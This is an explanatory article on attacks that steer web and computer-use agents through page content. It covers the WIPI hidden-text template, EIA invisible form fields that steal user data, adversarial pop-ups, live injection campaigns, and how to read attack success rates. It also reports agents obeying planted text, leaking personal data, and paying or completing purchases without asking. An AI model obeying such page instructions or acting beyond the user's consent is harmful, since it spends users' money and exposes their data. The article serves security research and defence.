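# Attacks on web and computer-use agents through page content: hidden instructions, fake form fields and pop-ups

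## How can the content of a page mislead an AI agent?

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and usually clicks and types on them to carry out a user's request. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer, usually by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Both act on the content they find, and much of a web page's content comes from people the user doesn't know. Anyone who controls part of a page can therefore try to steer the agent that reads it. Researchers published several such attacks in 2024, including WIPI, which relies on hidden text; EIA, which uses invisible form fields; and adversarial pop-ups.

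Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Lisbon on 12 May. The agent opens a travel site and observes the page. Its backbone model, the language or vision-language model that makes its decisions, receives this observation along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as typing "Lisbon" into the destination field, and the harness, the code around the model, performs it in the browser. The harness then captures the changed page, and the loop repeats through the list of flights, the passenger form and the payment page. At every step the model reads whatever the page contains. A single wrong click can take the agent to a different page, and all its later decisions then start from there.

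### Four views of one page

Some agents observe a page as text extracted from its HTML, the source code from which the browser builds the page. Many others use the accessibility tree, a text outline of the items on a screen, made for the screen readers that blind people use. A line in the tree might record that item 14 is a button labeled "Search flights". These agents use the tree because it is much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field for a weight in kilograms took up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree.

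A screenshot agent sees only an image of the screen and replies with the coordinates of the spot to click. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, uses screenshots as its main protocol because they work even when a program has no clean accessibility tree, which is a structured outline of its interface. A Set-of-Mark agent sees a screenshot with numbered tags on the clickable items, usually along with the accessibility tree, so it can answer "click 14" instead of estimating a position. The screenshot and the tree do not always match, and the agent's standing instructions in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) include a warning that an item in the tree may be missing from the screenshot.

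This mismatch matters a great deal to an attacker. Here is roughly what happens to different kinds of content, although the details vary with how each harness processes the page:

| Content | A person sees it | Text from the HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text on a white background | no | yes | yes | no |
| Text placed far off the edge of the page | no | yes | usually | no |
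| A form field of the "hidden" type | no | if the agent gets the markup | no | no |
| A comment in the source code | no | only in unprocessed HTML | no | no |
| Words inside a banner image | yes | only if the site supplies a description | only if the site supplies a description | yes |

Most of these gaps have innocent causes. Web developers have long placed text off-screen to give screen readers labels that sighted visitors don't need. An item missing from the agent's view can still have an effect. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that a hidden field does not appear in the accessibility tree, yet the browser submits it with the rest of the form.

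An agent that relies on screenshots sees what the user sees, but it is still vulnerable to anything an attacker can draw on the screen. An agent that combines screenshots with other channels is open to more attacks. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that hybrid agents gain flexibility but also have a wider attack surface.

Commercial products differ in how much unseen page content their agents can read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in or added web agent) in January and February 2026. All seven could read text on the main page that the user had scrolled out of view. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read hidden elements, while the agents in Chrome with Gemini, Edge, Firefox, Brave and Perplexity's Comet did not. Claude for Chrome, and Atlas in its "Agent Mode", could also read a password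 that the screen showed only as dots.

### Instructions that come from the page

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for an attack in which someone places instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them as if they came from its user. Before then, people had mostly worried about users typing prompts designed to get around a chatbot's rules. But when a model retrieves web pages and emails, a stranger can supply the prompt. Greshake and colleagues tested this on the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser and found that instructions on the open page influenced the model even when the text was invisible to the user.

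A model can obey instructions on a web page mainly because the application puts the user's request and the page's text into a single context. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) points out that applications built on language models have no reliable mechanism for preserving the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data. Developers can put markers around the page's text, and training can teach a model to give that text less weight, but the model still has to distinguish that text from trusted instructions each time.

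That judgment is hard because legitimate pages also contain many instructions. The airline's site has instructions to enter the passenger's name exactly as it appears in their passport, choose a fare before continuing, and tick a box about dangerous goods. An agent that ignored every instruction on the page could not finish the booking. A planted line telling it to "verify" the passenger on another site has the same grammatical form and may appear in the same place. Some legitimate instructions are even written for AI systems. In a scan of the public web for injected text, Google found site owners who asked AI summarizers to add relevant context for their readers, and classed this as benign.

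### Who can write on the page

The best available count suggests that site owners plant most injections. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections. Owners planted 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% came from contributors whose material the site hosts, such as people who post jobs, and 1.8% came from users who left comments or similar content. The researchers searched for known English phrases and largely missed pages behind a login, including most social media, so their count probably understates the share from ordinary users.

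A commenter needs no technical skill to mislead an agent. Websites strip executable code from comments to block attacks, but a sentence in plain English contains no code, so the filter doesn't remove it.

Advertisers and software suppliers have more control over a page than commenters do. Iqbal cites figures showing that third parties appear on 92% of pages and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. Many of these supply scripts, which run inside the page and can rewrite it. If an attacker gains control of a code library that the airline's site loads, the attacker can add text to every page that uses the library without touching the airline's servers. Browsers do little to reveal this, because they treat whatever an outside script writes into the page as the site's own. Iqbal found that on 1,270 real pages, browsers' standard records attributed 58.7% of third-party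 elements to the site itself.

### What an injection can reach

An injection that makes a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent spend money, send messages or read private mail, because the agent acts with the user's logins. Every browser that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested had access to the same personalized pages as the user. A page can also mislead an agent without hidden text. In a test that Iqbal describes, researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart store, and in some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

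The University of Washington study describes how an AI agent can bypass the *same-origin policy*, a protection web users have relied on for decades. Under this policy, a browser prevents content from one site from reading or changing content from another, even when one page embeds the other in a frame. An advertisement on a webmail page therefore cannot read the emails beside it, but an agent that reads the whole page can be manipulated into passing them on. In the attack, the advertisement contains an instruction for any agent that summarizes the page to enter its summary into a form inside the advertisement. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the emails and the advertisement together and fills in the form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The browser does not block this because no code has crossed from one site to the other.

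In four of the seven browsers (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet), the agent could read content from other sites embedded in a page, so a successful injection could make it hand over one site's data to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this theft only on Atlas, where it worked in both directions between the outer page and the embedded frame. They had no working injection for the other three. In a simple test, the user told the agent to do what the page instructed, and the models in those three browsers refused, though the researchers had not set out to write sophisticated attacks. OpenAI, which makes Atlas, declined their report, saying it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection. The count of four browsers therefore describes what an injection could reach once it got past the model, not how often one would get past it.

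### Injections on live sites

In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found two such campaigns on the open web. According to Zscaler's post of the same title, one campaign used a site posing as the documentation for a Python library. Its operator stuffed the page with keywords so that it would rank high in searches. The operator also used off-screen text and a block of metadata meant for search engines to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 license key. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and it showed human developers the same payment options.

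Zscaler then built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it on this site with 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money and deliberately had no spending limit, so it shows what the page could do to a rather permissive setup.

There is no known case of a real agent paying. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reported that none of the payments matched the small sum the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that the wallet was used in earlier scams. This is decent evidence that there were not many victims, although the wallet's public record would not show card payments.

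Hidden text can also target AI systems that review advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" whose hidden text pressed these systems to approve it. Unit 42 found a page with 24 separate injection attempts, apparently made in the hope that one would work. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

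Most injections found on the web are milder than this. Google's scan found mainly pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and efforts to keep AI systems away, along with a few crude attempts at data theft or destruction that looked like experiments. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two more search services, for a total of 15,387 injections, and counted only 13 that aimed to extract secrets. However, Google saw a 32% relative rise in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

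### Reading a success rate

Studies of these attacks usually report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack succeeded. An ASR means little unless the reader knows how the study defined success, which trials the rate was calculated over, and what the researchers assumed the attacker knew.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had collected by asking 13 models to summarize the affected pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarizing, even if the result was harmless, such as a reply in German. Zscaler's test counted payments, so a 4% success rate would describe very different risks in the two tests.

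The success rate depends just as much on which trials are counted. Over all 5,200 runs the injections worked about 1.6% of the time, but the rate was 3.9% when the models got plain text and 1.1% when they got HTML. Plain text removes the clues that a sentence was hidden, which may be why the injections worked more often in that format. Errors also lowered the HTML rate, because 20.3% of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, and an injection can't work if the model produces no output. Leaving those runs out raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so errors account for little of the gap.

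Small samples are another reason to interpret results cautiously. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks on an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 trials when it had only the accessibility tree and 11 of 105 when it also had screenshots, a difference well within chance. The agent completed its legitimate task in only 13 of the 104 tree-only trials, so part of its apparent resistance may be an inability to carry out the attacker's instructions.

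The people who wrote the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection could not know which model would read their page or what its user would want. Researchers often assume a better-informed attacker, such as one who knows the user's task or can try many wordings against the same model and keep the best. The most demanding assumption is an *adaptive attacker*, who knows which defense is in use and changes the attack in response. Such an attacker may get past a defense that stops every attacker who has to guess.

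## How do hidden text and invisible form fields work against agents?

The simplest way to exploit the gap between what a person sees and what an agent reads is to put instructions in invisible text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *WIPI* on versions of ChatGPT that could read web pages but not operate them. Some used plugins (add-ons from outside developers), and others were "GPTs", customized chatbots from OpenAI's store. In their tests, the attacker controlled a public page and knew nothing about the chatbot's internal instructions.

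The attack has two steps, retrieval and execution. In retrieval, the user gives the chatbot a web address, and the chatbot's web tool fetches the page, including the planted text. In execution, the tool passes that text to the model. The attack works if the model carries out the payload, which is the part of the text that states what the attacker wants.

Plain injected text often failed at one of these steps. The researchers put payloads on a copy of a public blog and had ChatGPT read it through Web Pilot, a popular plugin. The plugin cut long pages short, so text in the middle or at the end never reached the model in 50 tries. Text at the top usually did, but ChatGPT sometimes summarized the instruction as if it were part of the article. In other cases it refused because the instruction had nothing to do with the page, or it asked the user whether to go ahead.

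### The WIPI template

Wu and colleagues designed a template to get around each of these failures. It goes at the top of the page, where the web tool won't cut it off. The attacker first tells the model to ignore any earlier instructions, which may include the user's request, and not to summarize the page. The attacker then puts a fake confirmation before and after the payload so that the model doesn't stop to ask the user. This worked because ChatGPT did not check whether a confirmation came from the user or from the page. Finally, the attacker repeats the key sentences and then most of the block, so that a short instruction doesn't get lost in a long article.

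The researchers removed these parts in turn to see how much each one mattered on Web Pilot:

| Planted text | Success, all ten payloads | Success, payload that redirects the agent to another site |
|---|---|---|
| Payload alone | 35.5% | 0% |
| Full template | 97% | 70% |
| Template without the ban on summarizing | 31% | 0% |
| Template without the fake confirmation | 67% | 5% |
| Template without repetition | 75.5% | 5% |

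The template's ban on summarizing mattered most. Without it, the template did no better than the bare payload. Wu and colleagues suspect that the other parts made the conflict with the rest of the page more obvious. For the redirection payload, every part was close to essential, although each of these results comes from only 20 tries.

The researchers hid the text by shrinking its font to a tiny fraction of a pixel, matching its color to the background, making it fully transparent, or positioning it far above the visible page. The attack's success rate on Web Pilot stayed between 93% and 97% with every method because the plugin worked from the page's source code.

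Real site owners use low-contrast and tiny text more often than transparent or off-screen text. Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in ordinary page elements, 2,397 used colors too close to the background and 1,358 used tiny text, but only 20 used zero opacity and 20 used extreme off-screen positions. Some pages combined several methods. In their collection, 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's current task outright, which is also the template's first step.

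### What WIPI's success rates measure

In their main test, Wu and colleagues placed ten payloads on copies of four pages (a New York Times page, a Reddit page, a personal blog and a page of Google results) and tried each combination five times. The attack succeeded in 93.9% of tries on seven ChatGPT plugins and 90.9% on eight web-reading GPTs. It succeeded every time on three open models, which the researchers had to connect to the web themselves because none of the eight open-source agents they tried could load the test pages.

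These results are for chatbots from early 2024, and the plugin setup no longer exists. Users could not start new plugin chats from March 19, 2024, or continue old ones after April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum.

An attack counted as successful if the chatbot carried out the payload. Five of the ten payloads were harmless role-play requests, such as acting as a translator or a job interviewer. The other five asked the chatbot to summarize the conversation so far, open another site, promote a link, display an image or give wrong answers about Einstein. On Web Pilot, the role-play payloads worked 61% of the time without the template, compared with 10% for the others, and adding the template closed most of that gap.

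Redirection was the least successful payload on the plugins, working 63% of the time overall and from 35% to 100% depending on the plugin. On the GPTs, the least successful payload was the conversation summary, at 79%. Neither payload did any damage in the test. The redirect led to a site that ranks computer science departments, and the summary stayed in the chat. The experiment therefore shows that a page could control what the chatbot did next, but not that it could steal anything.

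In the main test, the user typed only a web address, so there was no explicit request to compete with the planted text. When the researchers added requests, such as one for a summary of the page, the attack's success rate on Web Pilot fell only from 97% to about 93%. With the summary request, the attack succeeded between 85.5% and 87% of the time on three other plugins.

All of these requests were still about reading a page. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) criticize WIPI for assuming that the attacker knows the user wants a summary, and for targeting chatbots that retrieve text instead of agents that complete tasks on websites. They also point out that WIPI disrupts the chatbot's normal work. This objection seems right to me if the attack is meant to be stealthy, since someone who asks about a news story and gets a simulated Linux terminal will know that something has gone wrong.

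### How SeeAct chooses what to click

In an Environmental Injection Attack (EIA), the attacker tries to steal a user's data without interrupting the agent's task. The attacker can change the site's code, either as a dishonest developer or by tampering with a software library the site loads, but does not know what the user has asked for or what the agent has done so far.

The target was SeeAct, a two-stage web agent introduced in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024). In the first stage, *action generation*, the backbone model uses a screenshot to describe the next action in words, such as typing a name into the recipient field. In the second, *action grounding*, it has to find the matching element in the page's HTML. A smaller model selects 50 likely elements, and the backbone model chooses among them in a series of multiple-choice questions,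 each with a "none" option.

Zheng and colleagues split the work this way because GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, was much better at planning than at locating elements on the page. It could complete 51.1% of tasks on live sites when people turned its written plans into clicks. When they drew numbered boxes on the screenshot instead, the model often described the right element but gave the wrong number. Multiple choice worked better, but it makes the final decision depend on HTML that the user never sees.

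### The EIA formula

Liao and colleagues write the attack as

h* = E(h, PI, α, β)

Here *h* is the original HTML of the page and *h\** is the altered version. The other terms are the attacker's choices:

- *PI* is the "persuasive instruction", a short text that presents the planted field as the right place for a certain piece of information.
- *α* is the opacity of the planted element, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The default is 0.
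- *β* is its position relative to the real field, which sits at P₀. P₊₁ is just above the real field and P₋₁ just below it. Higher numbers are further away in the page's nested structure, and P₊∞ and P₋∞ are the top and bottom of the page.
- *E* is the injection strategy. *Form injection* adds a new form that contains the instruction, either as text or in an *aria-label*, a description that web developers attach to an element for screen readers. *Mirror injection* copies the real field, including its style and naming, and puts the instruction in the copy's aria-label.

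The attacker also adds a script that submits the data without the agent having to press a second "submit" button. The script waits until the agent has stopped typing for one second, then sends the contents of the planted field to an outside server and deletes the field.

The researchers illustrate the attack with the recipient's name on the website of GameStop, a video game retailer. Suppose a user has asked the agent to send an order to Ana Costa, and the attacker has placed an invisible mirror copy of the recipient field just above the real one. The screenshot looks normal, so in the first stage the model correctly plans to type "Ana Costa" into the recipient field. In the second stage, it gets a list with two recipient fields, and the fake one has a label identifying it as the right place for the name. If the model picks the fake field, the agent types the name there, the script sends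 it to the attacker, and the field disappears. The agent then carries on with the order.

The model has little information to distinguish the planted field from the real one. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, point out that SeeAct's list doesn't show which HTML element corresponds to which part of the screenshot. An odd name or an extra label doesn't prove that a field was planted, because poorly designed legitimate pages have those too. They conclude that when two such fields appear, the agent should reject both.

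### Stealing one item of personal data

Liao and colleagues tested EIA on 177 steps in which an agent has to enter personal information. The steps come from *Mind2Web*, a dataset in which Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, collected more than 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the planted field and typed a value nearly identical to the correct one. These are some of the results for GPT-4V with an invisible element:

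| Strategy | Top of page | Just above real field | Just below real field | Bottom of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form injection, instruction in text | 46% | 67% | 66% | 12% |
| Form injection, instruction in aria-label | 55% | 55% | 40% | 18% |
| Mirror injection | 44% | 70% | 25% | 4% |

The study's 70% figure is the highest success rate among 24 combinations of strategy and position for this model. Averaged over all eight positions, the three strategies succeeded between 38% and 45% of the time. But an attacker who edits the page can choose where to put the field, so the higher figures are more relevant than the average. The researchers think the spot just above the real field works well partly because the model comes to the planted copy first.

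The two other backbone models, both open models from the LLaVA family, leaked less, at most 49% for the larger and 16% for the smaller. That may reflect weaker ability more than better security. Without any attack, GPT-4V got 78% of the steps right, compared with 55% for the larger LLaVA model and 10% for the smaller.

After a leak, the agent's next action was nearly always still correct, so the user would see the task proceed as usual. However, the experiment used saved copies of pages and tested one step at a time, with the earlier steps already filled in. An agent doing the whole task might get stuck before the checkout and so never leak a name there. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would need whole tasks on live, interactive sites.

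### Stealing the whole request

The user's full request can reveal much more than a single field. A request to book a flight, for example, may contain the dates, the route and an email address. To capture the full request, Liao and colleagues used a different instruction, which presents typing it out as an identity check.

With an invisible element, the attack's success rate was 0% because SeeAct chooses the text to type before it selects a field. The first stage uses only the screenshot, which the invisible element doesn't change, so the model still plans to type just the name. In the second stage, the hidden instruction can lead the model to select the wrong field, but it doesn't change the planned text. In these tests, the agent sometimes selected the planted field and entered the ordinary value there.

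The researchers therefore raised the opacity to 0.2 in a version they call Relaxed-EIA. The instruction appears faintly in the screenshot, so the model can read it in the first stage and plan to type the entire request. This worked in up to 16% of cases on GPT-4V but never on the LLaVA models, probably because they were worse at reading faint text and following instructions.

The 16% result for the full request is arguably more important than the 70% result, although it is much lower. An attacker who can add scripts to a checkout page doesn't need to fool an agent to get the recipient's name, because an ordinary script can copy whatever goes into the real field, as Liao and colleagues accept. But neither a person nor an agent would normally type the full request into the page, so an ordinary script would have nothing to copy.

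*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) places EIA among attacks that require a developer's or administrator's access to the site, an assumption it calls "often unrealistic in practice". Commenters and marketplace sellers have far less access than that, although tampering with a library the site uses would give an attacker enough.

### Scanners and warnings in the prompt

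Conventional security scanners did not detect either attack. Wu and colleagues submitted their pages to VirusTotal, a service that combines verdicts from 91 security vendors, and got the same results with and without the planted text. One vendor flagged the copied Reddit page, but it also flagged the clean copy. Liao and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged none of their altered pages. They attribute this to natural language looking harmless, but that can't be the full explanation, because EIA also needs a script that sends data to another server.

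Liao and colleagues then tried warning the agent with three versions of a defensive prompt, which mentioned prompt injection and told the model to rely on the screenshot and avoid elements not typically found on websites. Attack success rates barely changed. The researchers suggest this is because the planted instruction looks like normal guidance and the model has no clear idea of what a normal website contains. SeeAct's structure probably also contributed, because advice to trust the screenshot is of little use when the model can't tell which of two listed fields the screenshot shows.

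Yang and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Three versions of EIA succeeded about 42% of the time without a defense and between 43% and 53% with a defensive prompt. Success fell to between 3.5% and 17% when the researchers showed the model three worked examples of attacked pages, each with reasoning about the risk before the choice of action. The agent's accuracy on clean pages dropped only from 87.7% to 84.8%.

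This defense warrants caution for two reasons. The examples showed the same kind of attack that the researchers then tested. The researchers also counted a response as correct when the agent chose "none" and typed nothing, which protects the user's name but leaves the form unfinished.

### Can a filter remove the planted content?

Liao and colleagues argue against two obvious filters. A list of suspicious keywords would miss EIA's basic instruction, because real forms also tell people where to enter their details. Removing every element with zero opacity would break legitimate pages, where many elements start invisible and fade in.

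I find the second argument weaker than the first. A harness could leave the page unchanged and omit currently invisible elements from the model's list. An element that fades in later would then appear in a later observation. However, this could also omit controls the agent may need to click, because designers often place a transparent checkbox or upload control over a decorative one.

A bigger problem is that attackers can switch hiding methods. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser defense that inspects how the browser will display text. Its prototype mainly checks opacity and font size and does not calculate color contrast, so it could miss text colored to match its background, which was the most common method in Khodayari and colleagues' count.

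*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) avoids this problem by not looking for particular hiding tricks. The tool first searches a document for wording that resembles an instruction to an AI system. It then runs text recognition on an image of that part of the document to check whether the words are visible. It caught all nine hiding methods in Murray's test documents and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers.

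But those papers were PDFs, and web pages contain hidden text for many more legitimate reasons. The tool also took about 44 seconds per document on a collection of real files with planted prompts, which is too slow for an agent that has to check a page before every click. It would probably miss mirror injection, since it examines the text between HTML tags and EIA's instruction is in an attribute inside a tag.

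### Can the user catch it?

A person watching the agent might notice a badly made attack, because even an invisible field takes up space. The automatic insertion that Liao and colleagues used sometimes left a white gap above the real field. But they also made five pages on which the planted field was almost impossible to see. Four only required choosing a suitable position, and the GameStop page took some manual adjustment. SeeAct leaked the data on four of the five pages.

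Close supervision also defeats much of the purpose of an agent. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone having an agent book a flight while they drive. Even a user who is watching the screen may not scroll down to faint text at the bottom of a page. The researchers suggest supervising tasks that involve personal data more closely, including having the agent ask permission before it enters anything sensitive. With EIA, though, the user wants the agent to enter their name and would probably say yes. To expose the attack, the request would have to show exactly which field the agent was filling in, and the planted field can have the same name as the real one.

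## Why do agents click pop-ups that people would ignore?

EIA's designers hid the planted field so that someone watching the agent wouldn't notice it. By contrast, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, used pop-ups that look suspicious to any experienced user. They argue that if agents work with little or no supervision, it hardly matters whether a person could spot the attack. They also consider a visible pop-up a fair test, because if a person can finish the task with the pop-up on the screen, the agent should be able to as well.

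Pop-ups are also worth studying for practical reasons. Attacks through hidden HTML may stop working as agents come to rely on screenshots alone. Researchers have attacked screenshot-reading models by adding faint noise to images, but that takes thousands of optimization steps and transfers poorly to commercial models. A pop-up needs only ordinary words on the screen. An attacker could place one by buying an ad slot, injecting a script into a website or emailing the user a clickable image.

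### The four parts of a pop-up

Suppose a user asks the agent to change the username in a Chrome profile to Thomas. The pop-up that Zhang and colleagues built for this request has four parts:

- The *attention hook* is a few words in large type that connect the pop-up to the task. By default, GPT-4o writes it by summarizing the user's actual request, which here gives "UPDATE USERNAME TO THOMAS".
- The *instruction* asks the agent to click, and supplies either the pop-up's own screen coordinates or its numbered tag. The agent doesn't even have to work out where the pop-up is.
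- The *information banner* is a strip along the bottom with the word "OK", which makes the image look like a button.
- The *ALT text* is the written description of an image that screen readers use. It repeats the hook and the instruction, and it reaches only agents that read the accessibility tree.

The pop-up is made to look like the next step in the user's task. Unlike WIPI's template, it contains no command to disregard earlier instructions.

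### Two benchmarks with pop-ups added

Zhang and colleagues added these pop-ups to two existing benchmarks. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on a real operating system, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and uses scripts to check whether the agent achieved the result. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) has 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images on a classifieds site, a shop and a Reddit-style forum.

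In 2024, the best agent on OSWorld completed 12% of tasks, compared with 72% for people, and the best on VisualWebArena completed 16%, compared with 89%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86% on a later version of OSWorld, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

Zhang and colleagues used easy tasks, 50 from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, because the agents of 2024 failed most tasks even without an attack. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On OSWorld, each model ran both as a screenshot agent and as a Set-of-Mark agent, with a limit of 15 steps. On VisualWebArena, each model ran only as a Set-of-Mark agent, with a limit of 30 steps.

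At each step, the researchers' code found the largest part of the screen without text or controls and drew a pop-up somewhere inside it, so the pop-up didn't cover anything the agent needed. If the agent clicked it, the code recorded the click but nothing else happened, and the next observation usually had a pop-up too.

### What the 86% and 47% figures mean

The study's headline is an attack success rate of 86%. Success here means a click on the pop-up, and the rate covers every step at which a pop-up was on the screen. It is the average of three settings, each of which averages the five models:

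| Setting | Steps with a click on the pop-up | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshot agent | 93% | 15% | 3% |
| OSWorld, Set-of-Mark agent | 92% | 36% | 6% |
| VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark agent | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Average | 86% | 35% | 18% |

The other headline figure, a 47% fall in task success, is relative, as success fell from about 35% of tasks to 18%.

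Most of that loss was on OSWorld. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks take five steps or fewer, so an agent could waste many clicks there and still finish. OSWorld tasks are longer, and the attacked agents usually ran out of steps. However, some of the OSWorld agents completed few tasks even without pop-ups. As screenshot agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed only 8% and 6%, and each completed one fewer task under attack.

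Because clicking the test pop-ups leads nowhere, the results can understate the harm of a click and overstate the number of successful attacks. A real pop-up could send the agent to a scam site or download malware, which would do far more damage than a wasted step. But an agent stuck clicking a useless button adds another "success" to the count at every step, whereas a real pop-up would probably have taken it to another page after the first click.

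Most attacks also need more than a click to succeed. In the *ANGLER* benchmark (2026), agents engaged with pop-ups in 52.4% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in 17.1%.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

By default, the attacker in this study knows the user's request, the pop-up's exact position and how the agent tags the screen. Someone who buys an ad slot would normally know none of these. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed one part of the pop-up at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. These are the shares of steps at which the agent clicked:

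| Change to the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot | OSWorld, Set-of-Mark | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Hook based on a guessed request | 54% | 34% | 8% |
| Hook is a fake virus alert | 90% | 58% | 1% |
| Instruction to click "here", with no position or tag | 11% | 73% | 58% |
| Banner reads "ADVERTISEMENT" | 67% | 78% | 57% |
| Empty ALT text | not applicable | 68% | 43% |
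| Half the size | 87% | 90% | 60% |
| No words at all | 2% | 4% | 0% |

The agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up, so the text draws the clicks. Blank pop-ups still lowered GPT-4o's success on VisualWebArena from 64% to 53% of tasks. The full attack lowered it to 46%, so more than half of the loss there may have come from clutter. Part of that could be chance, since there were only 72 tasks, but Xie and colleagues had already found that unexpected windows confused agents.

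Pop-ups work much better when the attacker knows what the user asked for. To guess the request, the researchers gave GPT-4o the accessibility tree and asked it to name a button the user might want. This worked worst on VisualWebArena, perhaps because a shop or forum page gives few clues about which of its many items the user is after. Zhang and colleagues expect that an attacker with the user's browsing history could guess better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) provides some support for this, as GPT-4o fell for personalized pop-ups every time under one of two prompts.

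An attacker who doesn't know the user's request doesn't have to guess it, though. On OSWorld, the fake virus alert worked better than the guess with both kinds of agent. The screenshot agent tended to treat the alert as a problem to fix before starting the user's task. The Set-of-Mark agents also received the alert as ALT text, and the researchers suspect that safety training on text made them more careful. This training can't fully explain why the rate was 58% on OSWorld and 1% on VisualWebArena, but the two benchmarks also used different models.

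Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker mostly doesn't need the other information, such as the pop-up's position. That is true for Set-of-Mark agents, which can read the pop-up's tag off the image, but not for the screenshot agent, whose clicks fell from 93% to 11% of steps when the instruction didn't include coordinates. The screenshot agent was protected because it had trouble locating the pop-up by itself, and better models may not have that weakness.

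Real ads often have to carry a notice like the "ADVERTISEMENT" label, but the agents still clicked pop-ups with that label more than half the time. The researchers add that real notices are usually in small print, which would make them even less useful as a defense.

A typical malicious ad would carry a label, and its buyer would have to guess what the user wants and wouldn't know where on the screen the ad would appear. The study didn't test these handicaps together, so it has no success rate for what is probably the most common case.

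### A low rate per step can be a high rate per task

Zhang and colleagues also report a *task-level attack success rate*, the share of tasks in which the agent clicks a pop-up at least once. If a single click is enough to install malware, this is the right measure to use instead of the share of steps with a click.

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of clicking at each step, and the steps are independent. Over *n* steps, the probability of at least one click is

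1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 10% chance of clicking each pop-up and sees 15 during a task, the chance that it clicks at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%.

Steps are not independent, because agents click repeatedly in some tasks and never in others. In the study's data, GPT-4 Turbo with the strongest prompt defense clicked at 5.9% of steps and in 32% of tasks, whereas the formula, which assumes independence, would give 60% for 15 steps. With a reworded pop-up, it clicked at 10.4% of steps and in 44% of tasks, compared with 81% from the formula. The formula therefore overstates the risk of a click during a task by a factor of almost two here, while the per-step rate understates it by a factor of four or five. Part of the formula's error may come from tasks that ended early or had no room for a pop-up at some steps.

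Repeated attempts at the same attack show a similar pattern. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five attacks 25 times each on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when an attack counted as successful if any of its 25 attempts worked. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been close to 100%.

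### What the agents wrote before they clicked

The agents had to write down their reasoning before each action, so Zhang and colleagues could compare that reasoning with and without a pop-up. In one task, the user wanted to reopen a closed browser tab. The agent planned to use the keyboard shortcut when there was no pop-up, but when one appeared, it planned to click the "button" labeled with the attention hook, at the coordinates in the pop-up's instruction. The researchers describe the attacked agents as giving up their usual reasoning and passively following the pop-up.

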